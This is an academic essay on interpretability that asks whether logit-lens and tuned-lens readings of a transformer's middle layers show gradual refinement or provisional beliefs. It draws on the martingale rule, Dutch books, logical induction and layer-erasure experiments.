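$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_\ell) + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_{k-1})}{\partial h_{k-1}}$$

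The last factor is the gradient, the direction in which the penalty rises fastest. An update that points against the gradient makes its term negative, which lowers the penalty. Training for a low final penalty therefore encourages layers to improve the state step by step.

The logit lens also applies the final classifier to middle states, so this version of iterative inference does concern decoded predictions. However, training rewards only the total improvement across layers. Penalties of 3, 4 and 1 after three successive layers are as good as penalties of 3, 2 and 1 because both end at 1, even though the middle layer made the decoded prediction worse in the first case. Only measurement can settle whether networks improve the prediction at every layer.

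In four residual networks trained on small photographs, Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each update and the gradient. The cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, was negative on average at all depths and more negative in later layers. In two of the networks, the first updates were up to twice as long as the state they were added to, and removing them ruined performance. The team concluded that early layers learn new representations and later ones refine them.

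They also attached the classifier after each group of layers in the last stage, and accuracy rose very gradually. Much of the late improvement came from borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer. When the team ran the last group 20 extra times, with its output scaled down, accuracy on the borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. But the average loss on the test images also rose, so the extra steps improved some decisions while making the probabilities worse overall.

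Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but this is far more than chance would produce in 8.4 million dimensions, where only 5% of random pairs have a cosine below −0.0006. A cosine of −0.05 means that just 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest isn't necessarily wasted, because an update can be useful without following the steepest direction. Still, the measurement shows that layers reliably improve the prediction, not that this is most of what they do.

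Deleting any layer of Pythia except the first barely affected its predictions. Chang and Bergen (2025) offer a reason for the exception in *Bigram Subnetworks*. They fitted linear maps from each layer's states to the input vectors and to the final states, and measured how much each map rotated the vectors. The first layer turned the states sharply away from the current token and towards the next one. A defender could therefore say that a language model switches from representing the current token to predicting the next one in its first layer, and refines a single estimate from then on.

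The refinement view fits some known mechanisms poorly. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026), which starts from this view and re-applies a range of layers to the same state, gives induction heads as an example of how states evolve with depth. But the retrieval cue that an early layer writes for such a head helps it find the word to copy, and is not a rough version of that word.

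### Predictions that converge

The second step of the argument has plenty of support. Belrose and colleagues studied models with up to 20 billion parameters using the tuned lens, which fits a correction to each layer. They found that decoded predictions tend to converge smoothly on the output, and that each layer predicts the text better than the one before. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar trend in models of proteins. The pattern is not universal, since the predictions of a chess network develop much more unevenly.

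Some convergence is inevitable, however, because a tuned lens forecasts the output, and forecasting gets easier as less computation remains. Similarly, someone watching a cook and trying to guess the dish will usually guess better as the cooking goes on. The guesses may converge on a cake, but they are the observer's estimates, and the flour and eggs are not themselves an estimate of a cake. The third step of the argument requires the network itself to have an estimate.

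### Early guesses of frequent words

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) claim in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that networks refine their predictions across layers. In their "Guess-then-Refine" account, early layers make statistical guesses, and later layers turn them into words that fit the context. They studied GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, using tuned lenses that the method's inventors had already trained.

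The team sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens, such as "the", make up roughly a quarter of the text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, they accounted for more than 75% of the lens's top predictions, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent were the top prediction in only about 10% of cases at the first layer, and roughly four times as often in the final predictions.

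The last layer's top token differed from the first layer's in almost 80% of cases where the first layer predicted one of the ten most frequent tokens. When the first layer predicted a rare token, the two differed in close to 100% of cases.

Gupta and colleagues argue that early layers predict very common words because they have little information. Few attention layers have run, so little of the context has reached the last position, and the layers that store facts come later. Without context, the best guess for the next word is a very common one. On this account, "the" at layer 1 is a sensible provisional belief, which later layers revise as information comes in.

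Other results in the paper are also consistent with gradual refinement. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. For correct answers that were three tokens long, Pythia's first token took about 27 layers to emerge, the second about 20 and the third about 12. Later tokens are easier to predict once the earlier ones are in the text, as with "City" after "New York".

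### Whether the lens does the guessing

A tuned lens would produce the same frequent words if the early states told it nothing. Its training minimizes the average divergence from the model's output *p*<sub>L</sub>. A lens that cannot tell texts apart must give the same distribution *q* every time, and for such a lens

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,q)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,\bar p)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

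where *p̄* is the average of the model's outputs over all texts. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the lens, and the second is zero only if *q* equals *p̄*. The best uninformed lens therefore always returns the average output, in which common words come first.

Suppose a model gives "the" 0.4 and "Paris" 0.6 on half of all texts, and "the" 0.4 and "Rome" 0.6 on the other half. The uninformed lens returns the average, which is "the" 0.4, "Paris" 0.3 and "Rome" 0.3. It therefore always ranks "the" first, while the last layer always ranks "Paris" or "Rome" first. This looks like a guess being refined, even though the intermediate states contain no guess.

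Gupta and colleagues recognized that the frequent words might come from the lens, and they give three replies in their appendix. One is that the tuned lens does not give frequent tokens too much probability, because their average probability at early layers matches their average at the last layer. This can't settle the matter, because an uninformed lens would match the averages perfectly. In the example, "the" averages 0.4 in both the lens and the model.

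Proponents of gradual refinement also argue that if training biased the lenses toward frequent tokens, the bias would show up at every layer, since all the lenses have the same training objective, yet frequent tokens dominate only in early layers. But a lens falls back on average token frequencies only to the extent that it can't decode the state, and early states are harder to decode, so one would expect the bias to appear mainly in early layers.

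The third reply, an experiment, is more convincing. The team trained new lenses in which the token "the" counted only a thousandth as much towards the training objective. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. If the change worked as a simple weight on that token, an uninformed lens that could choose any fixed distribution should have cut the odds of "the" about a thousandfold. The result counts against the simplest version of the objection.

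However, the experiment changed the weight of only one word, and a tuned lens's output is constrained by the model's unembedding. If common words have similar entries in that matrix, a lens trained to give "of", "and" and the comma higher probability will also give "the" higher probability. Reducing the weight of all the common words together would be more informative, as would training a lens on states paired with the outputs of unrelated texts and measuring how often its top prediction is a frequent word.

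The first-layer lens clearly has some information to work with, since it doesn't give the same word every time. It probably uses whatever information it can get from the state and fills in the rest from the average. The average can matter a lot, as with the constant correction in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens, which is not trained, shows mostly rare words in the early layers of Gupta and colleagues' models. They attribute this to a failure of decoding, because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of rare tokens and only ten in the most frequent group. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the tuned lens as the only evidence for the early guesses.

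The lens can produce even a sensible guess that depends on the text. Chang and Bergen studied *bigram* predictions, which use only the current token to predict the next. They applied a learned linear map directly to the input vectors, before any layer had run, and compared the results with real bigram statistics. The two sets of per-token penalties had a correlation of 0.94 for Pythia 1B and 0.92 for a version of GPT-2 small, but only 0.62 for Pythia 160M. Without the map, the correlations were 0.63, 0.68 and 0.31 respectively. An input vector only identifies the current word, so the map supplied much of the prediction in the two cases with high correlations. Chang and Bergen conclude that the logit lens may miss existing predictions and that the tuned lens may report predictions the model hasn't made.

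Some of their evidence, however, suggests that early layers do contribute something to basic next-word prediction. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights (not counting the input and output vectors) closely reproduced bigram predictions when they set all the others to zero. The largest share of these weights was in the first layer's MLP, and removing such sets from full models severely damaged their predictions. But with the trained input and output vectors in place, the researchers could find weights that reproduced bigram predictions even in a network whose layers were random, and they don't claim that models make intermediate bigram predictions.

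### A state copied between two tasks

Gupta and colleagues first used the tuned lens to track models' intermediate predictions on tasks with a fixed set of answers. In multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D rose to the top ranks by about the middle of the network. The later layers then appeared to determine which one ranked first, and in Pythia-6.9B the leading letter kept changing. When the task was to label a text as positive or negative, "positive" ranked higher on average until the last layer. Their best evidence that doesn't depend on a lens comes from copying states between runs.

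The team then copied the state at the last position of a sentiment prompt into the same layer of a multiple-choice run. Pythia still answered the multiple-choice question with one of the letters when they did this in the early layers, but answered with "positive" or "negative" when they did it in the later layers.

In three of the four models, the first layer where valid answers filled the tuned lens's top ranks predicted the depth at which this change happened. In Llama3-8B, the lens put the change too late because invalid candidates such as "neutral" stayed near the top. The agreement in three models is evidence that the lens tracks something the network uses, at least in the middle and later layers.

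It is less clear that this something is a provisional answer. The copy replaces only one vector, and the multiple-choice question is still available at the earlier positions. After an early copy, many attention layers can still bring the question's format to the last position, but after a late copy too few remain. This would explain the result even if the early state contained no guess about the answer. The late result does show that by then the state largely determines which set of labels the model uses. It doesn't show that a temporary lead for "A" plays any part in choosing between A and B, since the experiment never swaps states between questions with the same options. It also doesn't show whether the model guessed "the" at layer 1.

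### Where the refinement takes place

If refinement happens in only part of the network, it matters where it starts. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, using mathematics problems, and found a sharp change near the middle of the network. In much of the first half, updates tended to point against the existing state, which suggests that layers were erasing information. In the second half, updates were smaller relative to the state and mostly reinforced it. The logit lens predictions began to approach the final output at about the same depth.

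They also skipped single layers and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though it affected the output about as much. The late layers therefore seem to make important contributions that depend only weakly on one another.

This supports the idea of many small adjustments, but it is an odd way to revise an estimate, since revising means looking at the current estimate and correcting it. The running count on an election night approaches the final result without any voter taking the count into account. Late layers may fall between these two cases. Each one takes the whole state as input, including everything the first half put there, and the experiment shows only that it is not very sensitive to what any one recent layer added.

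Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, followed this up in the Qwen-2.5 family. They recorded three depths: where updates start to reinforce the state, where the logit lens's divergence from the output drops below half of its maximum, and where the lens's five top tokens first share more than 30% with the final five. For the models trained to follow instructions, on grade-school mathematics, the depths as shares of the whole network were:

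| Model | Updates reinforce the state | Divergence halved | Top-five overlap above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 73% | 92% | 95% |

So in these models the logit lens shows little of the final answer until roughly the last tenth of the network. Hu and colleagues warn that the lens-based measures are somewhat unstable, and in one small reasoning model the divergence measure put the change at layer 1. Even so, their results make it hard to treat gradual convergence as a general fact about how predictions change with depth, because the tuned lens shows a long, smooth approach to the final answer while the logit lens on Qwen shows a late, steep one.

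Researchers also disagree about whether models use more depth on difficult problems, as they would if they kept revising an estimate until it was good enough. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more depth for questions with more reasoning steps or for harder mathematics problems. They also fitted linear maps between the layers of a small Qwen model and a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps. Hu and colleagues likewise found that models did not consistently use more depth for competition mathematics than for easy tasks, and that models trained for long reasoning did not consistently use more than ordinary ones.

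Individual predictions, however, settle at different layers. Belrose and colleagues found that, on all eleven tasks they tested, examples whose top tuned-lens answer stopped changing at a later layer also tended to be learned later in training. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, used the logit lens on several reasoning models and found that words like "and" often settled early, while results after an equals sign settled late. Across groups of sampled answers, a larger share of late-settling tokens usually went with higher accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.69 but varied widely, and was −0.66 for one model on one test.

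These findings are compatible, because a hard problem can contain many easy words, and an average over the whole text would hide the few that settle late. But Chen and colleagues count a token as settled at the first layer where its decoded distribution comes close enough to the final one, even if the distribution moves away again afterwards. Their results therefore show when a prediction first resembles the output, but don't establish that it gets there gradually.

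### From an estimate to a belief

The fourth step of the argument would fail even if the first three were true of every layer. A simple program can compute the square root of 2 by starting with 1 and repeatedly averaging its current value with 2 divided by that value. This gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. Each number is a better estimate of the same quantity than the last, and the program uses each one to compute the next, so the first three steps are far more clearly true of this program than of any transformer. Yet few people would say that the program ever believed the square root of 2 was 1.5.

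A defender can reply that the program's numbers have only one use, whereas the states of a language model affect much more. This is a good reply, but it rests the case for belief on the state's wider role instead of on gradual refinement, and in Llama 3.1 70B the two occur mostly in different layers. Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer at earlier positions only and measured the effects at later ones. The effects were large for layers in the first half and very small for those in the second half, apart from a few at the very top. So the updates that bring the decoded prediction closer to the output mostly affect the prediction of the next word, while the updates with wider influence come from layers where the logit lens prediction has barely begun to approach the output.

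## Whether the trajectory changes as beliefs should

If decoded predictions are provisional beliefs, each change between layers is a change of mind, which can be reasonable or unreasonable. Belrose and colleagues argue that the changes shown by the logit lens are unreasonable. A rational agent's credences don't drift in an easily predictable direction, but the logit lens's readings do, because at the middle layers they systematically give some words too little probability and others too much compared with the last layer. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the trajectory can't be read as a belief that responds to new evidence.

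### No expected change

The rule behind this objection follows from probability theory. Suppose a woman is 70% confident that a shop is open, and she is about to check whether its lights are on. She thinks that they are on with probability 0.6, and that seeing them on would make her 95% confident. This settles how confident she should be if the windows are dark. By the law of total expectation,

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\neg E)\,P(H \mid \neg E)$$

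where *H* is the claim that the shop is open and *E* is the observation that the lights are on. With her numbers, 0.7 = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325, so dark windows should bring her down to 32.5%. If she expected to end up more confident on average, she would have reason to be more confident already. A LessWrong entry titled *Conservation of Expected Evidence* puts this as a balance, in which a small chance of strong evidence one way offsets a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

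For a series of credences *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the rule becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_{n+1}(H) \mid \text{what the agent knows at step } n\big] = p_n(H)$$

Mathematicians call a series with this property a *martingale*.

The rule restricts only the average change. Suppose a reading gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 at layer 20, and the next layer raises this to 0.95 in four cases out of five and lowers it to 0.2 in the fifth. Anyone betting on a rise would usually be right, but the average is still 0.8, so the rule holds. Trajectories can also seem to head for their endpoint without breaking the rule. Someone who already knows that the model answered "Paris" will mostly see its probability rise through the layers, just as someone looking back at an election will mostly see the winner's chances rise. The smooth convergence of decoded predictions is therefore not evidence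 of irrationality. Such evidence requires a drift that can be predicted before the model gives its output, and Belrose and colleagues found a drift of this kind.

### Betting against a layer

Philosophers often defend the laws of probability with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has a credence of 0.51 in both a claim and its negation. She is willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for another that pays $1 if it is false. She spends $1.02 and gets back $1 either way.

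This trick doesn't work on a single lens reading, because softmax makes the probabilities sum to one. Belrose and colleagues have in mind a bet that exploits the drift between layers. Suppose the logit lens at layer 20 gives a word a probability of 2% on average, the last layer gives it 5% on average, and the word comes next 5% of the time. If the layer-20 reading sets the price, a ticket that pays a dollar when the word comes next costs 2 cents on average. A bettor who buys one ticket at each of 100,000 positions pays about $2,000 and collects about $5,000. She only needs to know which words the lens underrates, and can do this without understanding the text or running the remaining layers.

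The expected profit grows without limit as the betting goes on, but unlike a Dutch book, this doesn't guarantee a profit on any particular ticket. The expected profit also depends on the last layer being right about how often the word comes next. If the word came next only 2% of the time, the layer-20 price would be fair and the last layer's would be too high.

To measure the drift, Belrose and colleagues averaged each word's probability over all positions in a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the last layer. They call the lens unbiased if the two averages agree for every word *v*:

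$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_\ell(v)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p_L(v)\big]$$

The bias is the KL divergence between the two averaged distributions. In the example, if we lump all other words together, the error on the single word contributes only about 0.02 bits.

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even though this version of the lens kept the model's last layer. The lens's average probabilities for the words the model predicts were therefore too low by a factor of roughly 16 to 32, using a geometric average that weights each word by the probability the model gives it. By comparison, the bias between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits, or a factor of about 1.005. The measurements were published in 2023 and used a 2021 model on which the logit lens was known to work badly, so they are weak evidence of how large the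 bias is in other models.

The betting argument also has a gap, because the martingale rule concerns what an agent expects given her own credences, whereas Belrose and colleagues measured what happens on average. A doctor who moves from a region where a disease is rare to one where it is common may start out giving each new patient a 2% chance of having it. Test results will then raise her credences on average, and a local colleague could predict this. Her credences are still coherent, but they start from a false view of how common the disease is, which she should correct after seeing enough patients. The measured bias is therefore primarily evidence of poor calibration, and it is evidence of incoherence only if the agent could have known better.

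GPT-Neo was tested on the same kind of text it was trained on, so it isn't in the position of a doctor who is new in town. But unlike the doctor, its middle layers get no feedback on their estimates, if they have any.

### How the tuned lens removes the drift

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens. The reason lies in its training, which minimizes the average divergence of its reading *q*<sub>ℓ</sub> from the model's output *p*<sub>L</sub>. With normalization set aside, *q*<sub>ℓ</sub> comes from the scores *z* = *W*<sub>U</sub>(*A*<sub>ℓ</sub>*h*<sub>ℓ</sub> + *b*<sub>ℓ</sub>). If the score of token *v* rises slightly, the divergence changes at the rate

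$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, q_\ell)}{\partial z_v} = q_\ell(v) - p_L(v)$$

so raising a score helps when the lens gives the token too little probability and hurts when it gives too much. The vector *b*<sub>ℓ</sub> affects the scores through the unembedding and is the same for every text. At the minimum of the loss, no small change to it can help any further, which requires

$$W_U^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\big[q_\ell - p_L\big] = 0$$

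The expectation is the list of average errors, one for each token. By the equation, this list has no component in any direction that the unembedding reads. Any drift that a constant vector could correct is gone, because training has found that vector.

This is a little weaker than an average error of zero for every token, because *b*<sub>ℓ</sub> has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens and so can't correct each token separately. Suppose there are three tokens and the hidden state is a single number, which the unembedding multiplies by 1 for "tea", 0 for "coffee" and −1 for "milk". The condition then requires only that the average errors for "tea" and "milk" be equal. Average errors of 0.02 for "tea", −0.04 for "coffee" and 0.02 for "milk" satisfy it, but a bettor could still profit by buying "coffee". Normalization and imperfect training weaken the result further.

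The matrix *A*<sub>ℓ</sub> has a similar effect. At the minimum,

$$W_U^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q_\ell - p_L)\,h_\ell^{\top}\big] = 0$$

Together with the first condition, this means that the remaining errors in the directions the unembedding uses are uncorrelated with every number in the hidden state. Even a bettor who saw the state and set her stakes in proportion to any of its numbers would gain nothing on average from bets along those directions.

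These are real signs of coherence, but the network didn't produce all of them. Suppose a forecaster always puts the chance of rain three points too low, and an editor adds three points before the forecast is printed. The printed forecasts are unbiased even though the forecaster hasn't improved. The constant correction in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked the same way.

The logit lens may have caused the incoherence that the tuned lens removes. It leaves out what the later layers usually contribute, so its predictions will be off in much the same way whatever the network has worked out about the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, most of the bias disappeared when Belrose and colleagues changed the lens and left the network alone, which suggests that the lens was the source of most of it. Their objection therefore succeeds against reading the logit lens's trajectory as a rational agent's beliefs,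 but neither it nor the tuned lens's better record shows whether the network has such beliefs.

### Why unbiased averages are not enough

A trajectory can have the right average at every layer and still change in predictable ways. Suppose that on half of all texts the lens gives a word 2% and the model finally gives it 8%, and that on the other half the lens gives it 8% and the model 2%. Both averages are 5%, so the lens is unbiased. Yet whenever the lens gives 2%, the probability predictably rises to 8%. This violates the martingale rule, which applies to each state of knowledge separately and not just to the average over all of them.

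*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for a model's final outputs. The team had Llama-3.1-8B answer a commonsense multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context, and computed its exact probabilities for the options at every step. For a coherent predictor, the expected distribution after any number of further answers should equal the current one. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then steadied. The drift mostly disappeared when the team began the list with five answers that the model had given separately. Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary for coherence but not sufficient, so the drift proves a violation, but the model may still be incoherent after the probabilities steady.

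For a lens, the full condition also requires information to accumulate from layer to layer. Imagine that a model always ends up certain of either "Paris" or "Rome", each on half of all texts, and that an ideal lens reads the last position. At layer 20, the state contains enough information to determine the city, so the lens gives "Paris" either 1 or 0. Layer 21 erases this information from the position, and the lens gives 0.5. At layer 22, an attention head copies the information back from an earlier position, and the lens again gives 1 or 0. Each reading is the best possible forecast from the state at that layer, and the average across texts is 0.5 at every layer. But someone who remembers that layer 20 gave "Paris" 1 can predict at layer 21 that the reading will rise from 0.5 to 1. They could buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the model ends on "Paris" for 50 cents at layer 21 and sell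 it for a dollar at layer 22.

The martingale rule assumes that an agent doesn't forget. If each layer's state preserved everything in the previous one, an ideal lens's readings would obey the rule, because each reading would average over the possibilities that the next one distinguishes. But real layers can lose information, as the apparent erasure in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B suggests.

Even passing the test would not be enough to make the predictions beliefs. A number that goes up or down by 1 at random at every layer is a perfect martingale and also meets Greff and colleagues' condition, but it refines nothing and isn't an opinion about anything.

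### Thinking longer about the same text

A transformer has the whole prompt before its first layer runs, and no more text arrives during the run, so the model as a whole acquires no evidence. We have assumed so far that later layers do receive evidence, as the woman does when she looks at the shop windows. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, points out that the betting theorems about changing credences over time depend on substantial assumptions about which evidence an agent might acquire.

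At a single position, information that arrives from elsewhere in the text is something like evidence. For example, an attention head may move "basketball" from the name "Michael Jordan" to the last word of the sentence, where that information is new. An MLP can't move information between positions. It may add a fact stored in its weights, but that is closer to memory than to observation. Treating information from other positions as evidence would also mean attributing separate beliefs to each position, whereas people who say that the model believes something usually mean the whole model.

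For the whole model, moving from layer 20 to layer 40 is more like doing arithmetic. Someone who reads "17 × 24" has all the information needed for the answer. She may first think that it is around 400 and a minute later know that it is 408, without having observed anything new. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls her initial uncertainty *logical uncertainty* and contrasts it with *empirical uncertainty*. Its example is a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the output because we haven't seen the input, which might depend on a coin toss whose result we can't learn by thinking. Or we may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it, which we can settle by thinking.

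Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Under its laws, if *A* implies *B*, *B* is at least as probable as *A*. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from any true statement of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly coherent agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. The usual Dutch book argument supports the same requirement, since a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the agent doesn't can make a certain profit from her.

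This standard makes no sense for a transformer. The prompt and the weights determine the final output, so a perfectly logical agent who knew both would know the output from the start, and her trajectory would be flat. An unrestricted decoder also gives a flat trajectory. By this standard, every change between layers is irrational, including the useful ones. A fair test of a computation in progress needs a rule for reasoners who haven't yet worked out everything that follows from what they know.

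### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues propose such a rule as a market. On each day *n*, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every statement in a formal language, and a share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true. The price is the reasoner's probability for that statement. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, each following a strategy computable in time polynomial in *n*. A trader exploits the market if her possible gains grow without limit while her possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if none of these traders can exploit the market.

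The logical induction criterion weakens the Dutch book standard by counting a profitable bet against the reasoner only if a trader could find it with a quick rule of thumb, rather than an enormous calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion and that many properties of good reasoning follow from it. For example, a logical inductor learns to give a 7 about a 10% chance at very late positions in π if no quick method predicts the digits there. Its probabilities converge over time and obey the laws of probability in the limit.

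A version of the martingale rule also returns. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be a statement that the reasoner considers on day *n*, and *f*(*n*) some later day. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big]$$

where the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as *n* grows. On the left is today's probability, and on the right is what the reasoner expects today that its later probability will be. Garrabrant and colleagues call this "no expected net update". So even a reasoner who is only thinking, with no new evidence, should eventually stop expecting to change its mind in a particular direction.

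The objection of Belrose and colleagues therefore does not need the premise about evidence. If a bettor beats the layer-20 reading by running all the remaining layers, that shows only that more computation gives better predictions. But a bettor who beats it by always buying from the same short list of words needs almost no computation, and a good reasoner with enough feedback would have stopped offering the prices that make this profitable. The tuned lens's small, fixed vector *b*<sub>ℓ</sub> removes most of what such a bettor could earn.

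Logical induction is harder to apply to a particular layer. Its guarantees hold in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and GPT-Neo-2.7B has only a few dozen layers. Treating each text, rather than each layer, as one of the algorithm's time steps would provide enough steps, but a logical inductor learns from the results of each step, and a trained model's weights no longer change. Garrabrant and colleagues concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that the way their algorithm updates its probabilities is "not very transparent", and they leave open whether clear principles govern the individual updates. The theory describes what good reasoning achieves over time but gives no rule for how predictions should change from layer 20 to layer 21.

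A decoded prediction may be like a subtotal before tax, which is predictably lower than the final bill but misleads nobody, because the till adds the tax before the customer pays. Similarly, if the later layers reliably supply a correction that the layer-20 state lacks, the model's final predictions don't suffer. The missing correction is a fault only if the layer-20 reading was supposed to estimate the next word. The bias is therefore evidence against describing the state as such an estimate, but the state may still contain accurate information in another form.

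### Incoherent believers

A clear violation of the rule would not by itself prove that there is no belief. Ideal rationality requires credences that add up to exactly 1 and certainty in all logical truths, which Field (2021), in a review of *Unsettled Thoughts*, remarks is beyond most of us. People who overestimate their chances of finishing a job on time, and predictably lower their estimates as the deadline approaches, still believe at the start that they will finish on time.

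The philosopher Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* treats coherence as a matter of degree. According to Konek's summary in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, she shows that there is always some way of nudging incoherent credences towards coherence that makes them more accurate and less open to Dutch books. Konek argues that the strategy needs a small amendment. The result explains why coherence is worth having, and it applies to agents who already have credences. On this approach, if the lens reads the middle layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B correctly, a bias of 4 or 5 bits would mean that they have very poor beliefs rather than none.

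Complete language models also break the martingale rule when they reason in writing. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, gave six models forecasting questions, contested opinions from an internet forum and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A second model read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each step favoured a given answer. The team then fitted a line to the relation between the current credence *b* and its next change:

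$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

where ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. For a rational agent, the slope β<sub>1</sub> should be zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject when a single model reasoned step by step. High credences thus tended to rise relative to low ones, as if the models were talking themselves further into their first opinion. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the forum opinions. In forecasting, setups with larger slopes also tended to give less accurate predictions.

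He and colleagues use "belief" loosely, for the confidence a model expresses, and don't claim that models believe things as people do. Still, their results make it hard to single out the middle layers. If predictable changes in a layer's readings were enough on their own to show that the layer has no beliefs, the same reasoning would show that a model's considered answers don't express beliefs either.

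The same regression would need care if researchers applied it to a prediction trajectory. According to *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), random errors in measuring credences can make even a rational agent look as if it overreacts. If the errors have variance σ² and the true credences have variance Var(*b*), the measured slope tends towards

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(b) + \sigma^2}$$

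instead of zero. With a variance of 0.04 for the credences and 0.01 for the errors, this is −0.2. A reading that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one, and the drop looks like a change of mind. Independent errors of this kind can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, since they push the slope the other way. But a lens is at best a noisy instrument, and a trajectory that seems to swing back and forth may only reflect errors that differ from layer to layer.

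Staffel's later work suggests a different way to describe intermediate states. *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* distinguishes *terminal* attitudes, which people form as conclusions of their reasoning, from *transitional* attitudes, which they form along the way. A detective halfway through a case may be 60% confident that the gardener did it, without having reached a conclusion. Different norms apply to the two kinds, so a transitional attitude need not meet the standard for a terminal one. Staffel argues in *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* that credences can be of either kind, but beliefs are appropriate only as terminal attitudes.

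The idea of a transitional credence fits the layers of a network better than the idea of a belief does. If Staffel is right, a decoded prediction at layer 20 could at most be a transitional credence, and only the final output could express a belief. Her view also makes the predictable drift a weaker objection, because people often know roughly how a first estimate will change when they work it out properly. A builder may quote a first figure from memory, aware that such figures usually turn out too low. But the detective's 60% is an attitude she really has, and it influences which witness she questions next. A decoded prediction would have to influence the later layers in a similar way before it could count as even a transitional credence.

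## Whether the decoded content is used, and whether it is a prediction

The detective's 60% matters because she uses it to choose which witness to see. The content a lens decodes might have no such effect on later layers. A network's layer-20 state could encode "Paris" in a form that a lens can decode but no later layer uses, while the network produces "Paris" by another route. The lens reading would then match the output every time, even though the decoded content didn't contribute to it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers of the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

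To find out whether later layers use the decoded content, researchers have to change the intermediate state and see whether the output changes with it, because content can be decodable without affecting the output. Some of these experiments also provide evidence about whether the content that later layers use is an early version of the next-word prediction.

### Erasing what the tuned lens relies on

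Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens in this way in 2023. They first searched for the directions in the hidden state that the lens depends on most. A direction is a unit vector *v*, and a state contains some amount of it, which is a single number. To erase the direction, they replaced that number with its average over a large sample of text, so that it no longer distinguished one text from another. The influence of *v* on the lens is the average divergence between the readings before and after:

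$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\Big]$$

where *f* is the lens and *r*(*h*, *v*) is the state with *v* erased. The search found the most influential direction, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on.

The team then erased the same directions in the model itself, let the later layers run and measured how much the output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was more sensitive than the lens, since erasing even the directions that the lens barely used changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

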